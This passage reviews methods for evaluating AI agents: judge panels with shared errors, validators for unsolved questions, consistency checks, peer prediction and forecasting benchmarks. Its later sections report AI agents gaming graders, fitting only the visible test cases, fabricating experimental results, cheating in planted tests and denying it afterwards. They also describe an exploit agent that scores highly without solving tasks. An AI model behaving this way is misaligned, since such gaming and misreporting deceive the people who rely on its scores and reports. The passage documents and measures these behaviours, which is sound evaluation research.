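All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since a third of the pairs came from the ones people had disagreed on most. But Kohli also found only two effective votes when the judges chose the better of two responses to a request.

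Newer and more accurate models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten weaker judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

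A higher number of effective votes does not always make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, they got 3.8 effective votes, but the majority was right less often than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, so weak judges can raise the count even when their errors make the majority less accurate. Nie and colleagues saw the same problem in UQ, where a majority of five models had a precision of 18%, compared with 22% for one judgement by o3. Requiring both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve an answer gave a precision of 40%, though this figure is based on only 40 accepted answers.

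### Passing answers that people checked

Nie and colleagues ran the three-stage validator on models' answers to the 500 unsolved questions. The best model, o3-pro, passed on 15% of them. People then checked as many of the passing answers as they could. In some cases, the person who had asked the question did the checking.

| Model | Answers that passed, of 500 | Passing answers checked by September 2025 | Confirmed as right |
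|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some models passed on the same questions, so 144 different questions had at least one passing answer. People checked 91 of these and found that 10 (11%) had a right answer. The share among all 144 is probably higher, because it is usually easier to show that an answer is wrong than to confirm that it is right, so the checked answers include more of the wrong ones. The share would be 7% if none of the other 53 questions had a right answer and 44% if all of them did.

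The pass rates also indicate that the validator was stricter on UQ's unsolved questions than on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted 11% of wrong answers. At that rate, a model that got everything wrong on UQ would have passed on about 11% of the questions, yet every model in the table except o3-pro passed on fewer. With the error rates from that exam, the formula for recovering true accuracy would give Gemini 2.5 Pro an impossible accuracy of about −27%. The validator may also have rejected more right answers on UQ.

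A small check by human reviewers supports this. They judged four models' answers to 25 of the questions, 100 answers in all, and found only one that was right. The validator accepted that answer and two wrong ones, so it agreed with the reviewers on 98. A program that rejected everything would have agreed on 99. With only one right answer, the check gives almost no evidence of how many right answers the validator misses.

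Nie and colleagues built a public website where experts can review the answers, and they rank models by confirmed solutions instead of passes. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* showed nine systems and only 10 solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, 17.6%, but ranked sixth because UQ listed no confirmed solutions for it. Its answers may be wrong, or nobody may have checked them. UQ still marked a Gemini answer from August 2025 as needing human verification. The site had no results for the leading models of 2026, so its ranking is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

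Even with better statistics, people still need to check answers. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and others that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias with human-checked answers can at most halve the number of checked answers an evaluator needs.

### When judging is as hard as solving

Nie and colleagues designed UQ on the hypothesis that models are better at judging answers to hard questions than at producing them. In their test on Humanity's Last Exam, o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers. They also found that judging improved faster than answering as models became more capable.

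The two percentages are not comparable, however, because a judge chooses between only two verdicts, while a question has countless possible answers. Since o3 was the best of the models at answering, at least 80% of the other models' answers must have been wrong, so a judge that rejected them all would have scored at least 80%, compared with o3's 65%. The ratio of acceptance rates in the first table is better evidence that o3 can distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but it doesn't show how this compares with o3's ability to find answers.

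Judging an answer is easier when a program can do the decisive check, as with a factorisation or a proof in Lean. Nie and colleagues add that a validator for physics could check units and conservation laws. They left such checks out of UQ because they wanted methods that work for every subject.

For other questions, checking an answer requires most of the work of finding it. To answer one UQ question, a model must identify the first overland road from Sweden to Finland. A historian could confirm from a single document that a proposed road existed, but would have to search earlier records to confirm that it was the first. With a long proof, finding a subtle gap may require the same insight as proving the theorem. The UQ validator could not look anything up, so it missed references to works that do not exist, a common fault in the wrong answers.

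A model that is better at answering questions is not necessarily better at judging answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was worse at judging when both used a simple prompt.

### Preferences for an author, length and confident prose

A judge's rating can also depend on who wrote an answer and how it is written. With simple prompts, Nie and colleagues found that Gemini overrated its own answers much more than other models' answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated all the models' answers. These biases changed the rankings so much that each of the four answering models came first under at least one of the six validators. Only the strongest validator reproduced the true order.

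The three-stage validator removed most of this favouritism on Humanity's Last Exam, but its effect on the unsolved questions is less clear. There, people confirmed 7 of the 85 checked answers from OpenAI's models (8%) and 4 of the 21 from other companies' models (19%). This difference would fit with o3 accepting wrong answers more readily from OpenAI's models, but the numbers are small and the checked answers were not a random sample. The same doubt applies to *Into the Unknown*, where GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers.

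A model acting as judge may favour its own answers even when the author's name is hidden. Panickssery and others, whom Nie and colleagues cite, reported in 2024 that models recognise their own text and favour it. Nie and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zheng and others, in which GPT-4 agreed with people about 80% of the time but could favour longer answers or an answer in a particular position. Evaluators can cancel out the effect of position by shuffling the answers, as Hossain and colleagues did. They can measure a preference for length by padding answers without changing their content and counting how many verdicts change.

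Fluent wrong answers are harder to catch, because the judge must know enough to spot the error. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) instructed the same model to answer questions honestly in one condition and deceptively in another, then tested whether a judge's scores revealed which answers were honest. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the scores were worse than random guesses. The models tested date from 2024, but evaluators face the same situation on unsolved questions, where no judge is known to be stronger than the agent.

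### Consistency checks

An evaluator can sometimes prove that an agent is wrong without knowing the correct answer, by finding that the agent's answers cannot all be true. This method, called metamorphic testing, can also expose a faulty program for e^x. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied it to AI systems whose individual decisions people cannot judge.

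A consistency rule pairs a relation P between several inputs x₁, x₂, … with a relation Q between their true answers y₁, y₂, …. Whenever P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold too. If the system's outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), … for such inputs violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which.

In chess, some of a model's errors can be found without knowing the correct answer. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change the expected result. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on 200,000 such positions. Its ratings of the original and the rotated or mirrored version differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When two ratings differ by more than 0.5, at least one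 must be wrong by more than 0.25, so the check also gives a minimum size for the error.

A consistency check can also give a minimum error rate. If an agent contradicts itself on 10 of 100 separate pairs of questions, at least 10 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 95%. The check can't give a minimum accuracy, because a chess program that rated every position 0 would pass the rotation test perfectly.

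The number of contradictions found also depends on how hard the evaluator looks for them. A search program that bred difficult positions found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced its consistency failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Rules also exist outside mathematics and games. Fluri and colleagues found cases in which GPT-3.5-turbo was more likely to grant a suspect bail after they added crimes to the suspect's record. They also found contradictory forecasts. Good rules are harder to find for a single open question. An evaluator could ask for the first road from Sweden to Finland in several ways and compare the dates, but an agent that gave the same wrong date each time would pass. UQ's cycle-consistency check is weaker still, since it tests only whether an answer fits its question and can't prove that the answer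 contains an error.

### Peer prediction

Economists have studied how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them, for example in opinion surveys or product reviews. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described peer prediction, which scores each answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. Qiu and colleagues adapted this method to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability that participant t would give its actual answer, A_t. It then sees participant s's answer, A_s, and estimates the probability again. Participant s scores

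log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t),

and the procedure repeats this for all pairs of participants and averages the results. If A_s raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it leaves the estimate unchanged, the score is 0, and if it lowers the estimate to 10%, the score is −0.92.

Subtracting the first estimate keeps participants from scoring highly by giving the answer everyone expects. If the expert already sees a 90% chance that another participant will say "no", one more "no" might raise this to 95%, for a score of 0.05. Agreement on an unusual answer that raises the estimate from 5% to 50% scores 2.3, whereas a majority vote would treat the two agreements alike.

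Peer evaluation differs from peer prediction, in which the expert gives no opinion on whether an answer is good. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks anonymous answers from all the models, including its own. Those rankings are opinions about quality, with the biases of any model judge.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else answers honestly, no participant can expect to gain by lying. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward, but some can give an equal one. For example, if all the participants swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well.

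The proof assumes that all the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and show that honesty is still approximately the best strategy without it if the pool of models is large and varied. Neither version of the proof covers participants who coordinate their lies. The incentive also works only on models that were trained on the score or are trying to raise it during the test.

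The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the scoring expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In evaluation, peer-prediction scores still separated honest from deceptive answers when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. A weak expert can be enough because it only has to detect which answers are related and doesn't need to know which are true.

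All of these experiments used questions with known answers, which the researchers hid from the expert and used only to measure accuracy. The method has a more basic limit on unsolved questions, because it rewards participants for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true. If most models have learned the same false theorem, a model that honestly reports it helps the expert predict the others' answers and gets a high score. A participant that had found the mistake could score lower, since its answer might do little to help the expert predict the others'. The correlations that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured suggest that such shared mistakes are common.

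## Questions whose answers arrive later

Forecasting benchmarks ask agents about future events, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. Even the examiner does not know the answer when the agent replies, so there is no answer key to leak. The event eventually shows which forecasts were right, whereas peer prediction has no outside fact to check answers against and can reward a shared mistake.

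### One round of a live benchmark

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that automatically adds new questions to its question bank every night. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from other forecasting platforms. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, come from templates filled with regularly updated statistics. A round now has 250 questions of each kind, according to *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026).

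The organisers finalise the questions ten days before the deadline. In the original design, AI teams received them only 24 hours before the deadline, which left little time for people to answer by hand. For each dataset question, the agent gives up to eight probabilities, for dates between seven days and ten years after the deadline.

The examiner has to name in advance the source that will resolve a question, or settle its answer. The question about Niger uses ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, and a market question uses the platform it came from. These sources can be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially.

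*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live benchmark for agents that use tools. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark's weekly rounds, which have submissions on Wednesdays and four levels of difficulty. Choosing from a short list counts for 10% of the score, and finding several correct answers by a wide search counts for 20%. Open questions about stable quantities count for 30%, and those about volatile quantities count for 40%. An agent that scored 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on the four levels would get 40% overall (8 + 12 + 12 + 8), although its plain average is 50%.

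The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs FutureEval, which includes tournaments for AI systems. In the spring tournament, Metaculus released a question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Most forecasting benchmarks use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and an agent that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

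Suppose an agent believes that protests in Niger have a 70% chance of rising. The table shows what it can expect from reporting this figure or a different one.

| Reported probability | Score if protests rise | Score if they do not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If an agent estimates a probability of q and reports f, its expected score under that estimate is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only if the agent reports its actual estimate, so any exaggeration or excess caution worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit.

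The second term depends on the question, and no forecast can reduce it. Average scores on different question sets are therefore not comparable, and rare events have little effect on them. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance of happening. An agent that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. A second agent has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers its score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15. It scores about 0.10 overall, so it appears better.

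### Comparisons with expert forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. In the first round, in July 2024, the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best model. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later reported Brier scores, for which lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute expected models to catch up in late 2026.

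In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters' accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent news. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

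The superforecaster data in this comparison are old and limited. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty, and it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but both points are fair. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

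Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of leading AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team's average score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20.03. In February 2026, Metaculus had cited projections that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

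Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every AI system. The AI team lost on 64% of the questions but often won by larger margins, so the near-tie depends partly on a few big wins.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

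Finishing first in such a large field takes some luck. Taking three of the top five places is stronger evidence of skill, although the AI systems may have made similar bets. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months. The scoring also favours entrants who are close to the truth for longest, which helps a program that can follow the news day and night.

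### Market prices that agents can copy

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from the day it finalized the questions. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 36%, so an agent can do fairly well by submitting that number as its forecast. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus uses ForecastBench's published index to see how much agents improve on the market price. Higher scores are better. For market questions, the index is 100 × (1 − √(D + C)), where D is the forecaster's average Brier score minus that of the market price at the deadline, and C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions. For the superforecasters, D is −0.0173 and C is 0.0769, which gives 75.6. The table shows the results from August 2026.

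| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The supplied price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the price they were given than by adjusting it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than copying. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters were significantly worse than "the price they were shown", but that test used the price at the deadline, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the one supplied, and therefore harder to beat. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no forecaster demonstrably beat the newer price, though Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest.

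The superforecasters were also given the market price, so the machines gained no advantage over them by copying it. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters by how much they improve on the crowd's forecast. That score would matter to a company with a question that no market covers, because an agent would have no price to copy.

Comparing index scores from different dates can be misleading. The superforecasters scored 80.3 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, and 75.6 in August. Their forecasts and D had not changed, but C had risen because the pool of resolved questions had become harder for the market.

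### Delays, linked events and convenient questions

A new system does not appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard for 50 days, and a ten-year forecast from the first round will not resolve until 2034. By the time such long forecasts can be scored, developers will have replaced the models that made them.

A long list of questions may contain few independent events. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election in which each side has an even chance of winning, and agents are graded by Brier score, where lower is better. An honest agent gives 50% to each question and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that one side will win and answers every question with certainty, scoring 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Its expected score is 0.5, twice the honest agent's, yet it beats the honest agent half the time. The Brier score rewards honesty if the agent wants the best average score, but a contest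 rewards the best rank. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. They recommend testing agents over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess cannot decide the ranking.

Test designers also need questions with clear answers, which are often not the questions people most want answered. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises live benchmarks for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Good Judgment objects to a market question about whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

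Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. If nobody changes the funding, the question never resolves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Parity on ForecastBench may therefore not carry over to conditional questions.

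### Leaks in tests on past events

Developers who cannot wait for future events can use backtesting, in which an agent answers questions about past events as if they had not happened yet. Backtesting gives immediate results, but the answers already exist and can leak to the agent in several ways.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and an examiner reuses the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. An agent that knows the test date can deduce that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. They recommend using only questions for which the examiner could have verified every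 possible outcome by the test date.

Writing questions from old news articles causes a different bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what did not. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this in advance, so the question suggests that the event occurred. On one set of questions made from news, even weak classifiers were more than 80% accurate.

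A search limited to earlier dates can also return later information. The effect is like search-time contamination, except that the agent finds ordinary news instead of a copy of the benchmark. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to the months before October 2024 and still found a page, dated January, about the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. Removing such pages is not enough, because today's search engines also rank old pages by what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

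An examiner can keep the agent from seeing pages published later by giving it a frozen collection of old ones. But *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that the agent then can't search the live web, which is part of the skill being tested.

A model's training data may also include text from after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. Using a model's release date as the limit is safer but leaves fewer past events for the test.

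Paleka and colleagues claim that the high scores in earlier studies are hard to trust while these leaks remain possible. They do not claim that the leaks explain those scores.

### Consistency before the event

Contradictions between forecasts can be found before the outcomes are known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether these contradictions can predict accuracy. One of its ten checks requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another applies to conditional probabilities: if an agent gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance of raising taxes if it wins, it must give a 20% chance to the party winning and raising taxes.

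To measure the size of a contradiction, the researchers treat the probabilities as prices and calculate how much a trader could be certain to win by betting against them. If the agent gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, this profit is

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

The check on opposites scores how inconsistent a model's probabilities are for an event (a) and its opposite (b). The score is zero when a + b = 1. It is about 0.01 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, and the researchers set 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from forecasting platforms.

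The researchers then compared these measurements with Brier scores for forecasters built on eight models from 2024. In the table, a correlation near 1 means forecasters with larger contradictions had worse Brier scores.

| Measure | Correlation, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation, questions made from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
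| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Combined, the checks predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than scores on an exam unrelated to forecasting did. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check did well on both question sets and with both measures, so its result is unlikely to come only from picking the best of ten checks. It is also harder to pass without thinking. An agent that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording but fails the conditional one, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second event given the first imply a 25% chance of both.

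Greater consistency does not by itself make forecasts more accurate. The researchers wrote a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program targeted, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved. Optimising an agent for these checks could therefore make them useless as a sign of its accuracy.

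The researchers also released 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve by or in 2028. Evaluators can run the checks now, but they won't know whether consistency predicts accuracy over such long periods until the questions resolve.

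## High scores without the work being done

Training an agent to pass consistency checks could make its forecasts consistent without making them accurate. Every grader carries a similar risk because it measures a proxy, which is something observable that usually accompanies success. A program can pass a set of software tests and still give wrong outputs for inputs the tests don't cover. A rubric item can confirm that a number appears in a log even if no experiment produced it.

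Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent raises its score by a route that does not accomplish the intended task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. A high score can hide three different failures:

- The grader accepts an empty or wrong result. Even a program with no abilities can profit from this.
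- The agent improves the visible score at the expense of the goal, for example by writing code that handles only the inputs in the supplied tests.
- The agent misreports what it did, for example by describing an experiment that it never ran.

### Graders that accept empty results

τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried a program that gave an empty response to every request. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%. The grader could not distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing.

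Zhu and colleagues argue that a sound test must meet two conditions. Task validity means an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the grader passes a result if and only if the agent succeeded. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

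The faults distorted scores by very different amounts. An agent could get full marks on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input. Loose text matching inflated scores on WebArena, a web-browsing test, by only 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues put the largest relative errors at 100%, which for an overestimate means a score double the correct one.

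In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight major AI benchmarks for faults that an attacker could exploit. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's program did not solve a single task, yet scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

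The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May and covers ten benchmarks. It presents BenchJack, a coding agent that studies how a benchmark calculates its scores, lists possible faults and writes a program to exploit them. The program may use only information and actions available to an agent during a normal test. BenchJack found 219 faults and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. One of the nine was OSWorld, where the April program had reached only 73%, so such scores depend partly on how hard the attacker tries.

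The most damaging faults were in the basic design. Some graders shared an environment with the agent, and others relied on test results that the agent's submission could alter. A fault like this can affect every task in a benchmark, while many of the other faults affected only one task each.

Both audits show what an attacker could achieve but don't measure how much of a published score is false. Wang and colleagues cite one case that affected a real model's score. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's recorded history. Without those answers its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

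### Work that fits only the visible cases

An agent can also do real work that succeeds only on the cases it can test. In OWE-Bench, agents develop engineering solutions on provided cases, and evaluators score the final version on hidden ones. On the 21 of 26 tasks where Cole and colleagues applied the same formula to both sets, scores were 18 percentage points higher on the provided cases. One software submission in seven passed every check on the provided cases and scored zero on the hidden ones.

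Part of this gap comes from the test itself, since some hidden cases were designed to differ from the provided ones. On the nine tasks where both sets were drawn the same way, the gap averaged 10.6 points, and on five of them it was at most 3.1. A large gap therefore does not prove reward hacking. An agent may have tried to write a general solution and failed.

Some agents exploited the visible cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon added shortcuts to a database program that relied on quirks of the visible data. In another task, reconstructing machine parts from drawings, the model's best attempt rebuilt two visible parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two similar hidden parts. Its average gap between visible and hidden scores was 35 points across all tasks. Ranking models by their visible scores would have moved it from eighth place to fifth, though most models' ranks would have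 changed little.

Cole and colleagues asked the models to predict each run's score on the hidden cases from its log. The models overestimated this score by 21 points on average, and they predicted a gap of only 5.5 points between scores on the provided and hidden cases.

Code that passes tests can also fall short of what a user needs. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this with SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 code changes (PRs, or pull requests) by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, without knowing who had written which change.

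The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, and a programmer could have fixed them after a first review. The agents had no chance to revise their work, so METR does not claim that they are incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

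### Reports of work that never happened

When an agent writes up its own research, the grader may have little to go on besides the agent's account. *MLR-Bench* (2025) contains 201 machine-learning research tasks from conference workshops. Language models produced coherent ideas and well-structured papers, but in about 80% of cases the coding agent's experimental results were fabricated or invalid. That figure includes faulty experiments as well as invented numbers, so it is not a rate of deliberate fraud. The systems tested date from early 2025, but the problem has persisted. Of the 135 papers that Lee and colleagues collected in 2026, 114 failed their integrity check.

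Agents can fake other kinds of work too. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*) that his team first noticed such shortcuts in a test based on freelance jobs. For instance, an agent might use an image generator to fake a rendering of a 3D model, and a client who looked only at the picture could think the model existed.

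Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

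When AISI asked about these attempts, the models did not consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was not reliable evidence either, because it often omitted the cheating.

### Planted opportunities to cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Mazeika's organisation, compares how readily different agents cheat. Most of its tasks have three parts: a situation that calls for independent work, a clue that leads to a forbidden aid, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer but cheats if it opens the coordinates file.

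The benchmark's ten categories count equally. An unsuccessful attempt to cheat counts as much as a successful one. The table shows four of the categories and the average over all ten.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 39% |
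| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 100% | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 55% | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 94% | 34% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 82% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 40% | 93% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

The averages combine very different results across categories. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on the software tasks and always did in knowledge work. More than half of Claude Opus 5.5's total comes from mathematical research, where agents must prove an open conjecture and can find a link to a planted proof.

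Scores also depend on the harness. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's harness with a general one, Muse Spark's average over nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 51.7% to 49.2%.

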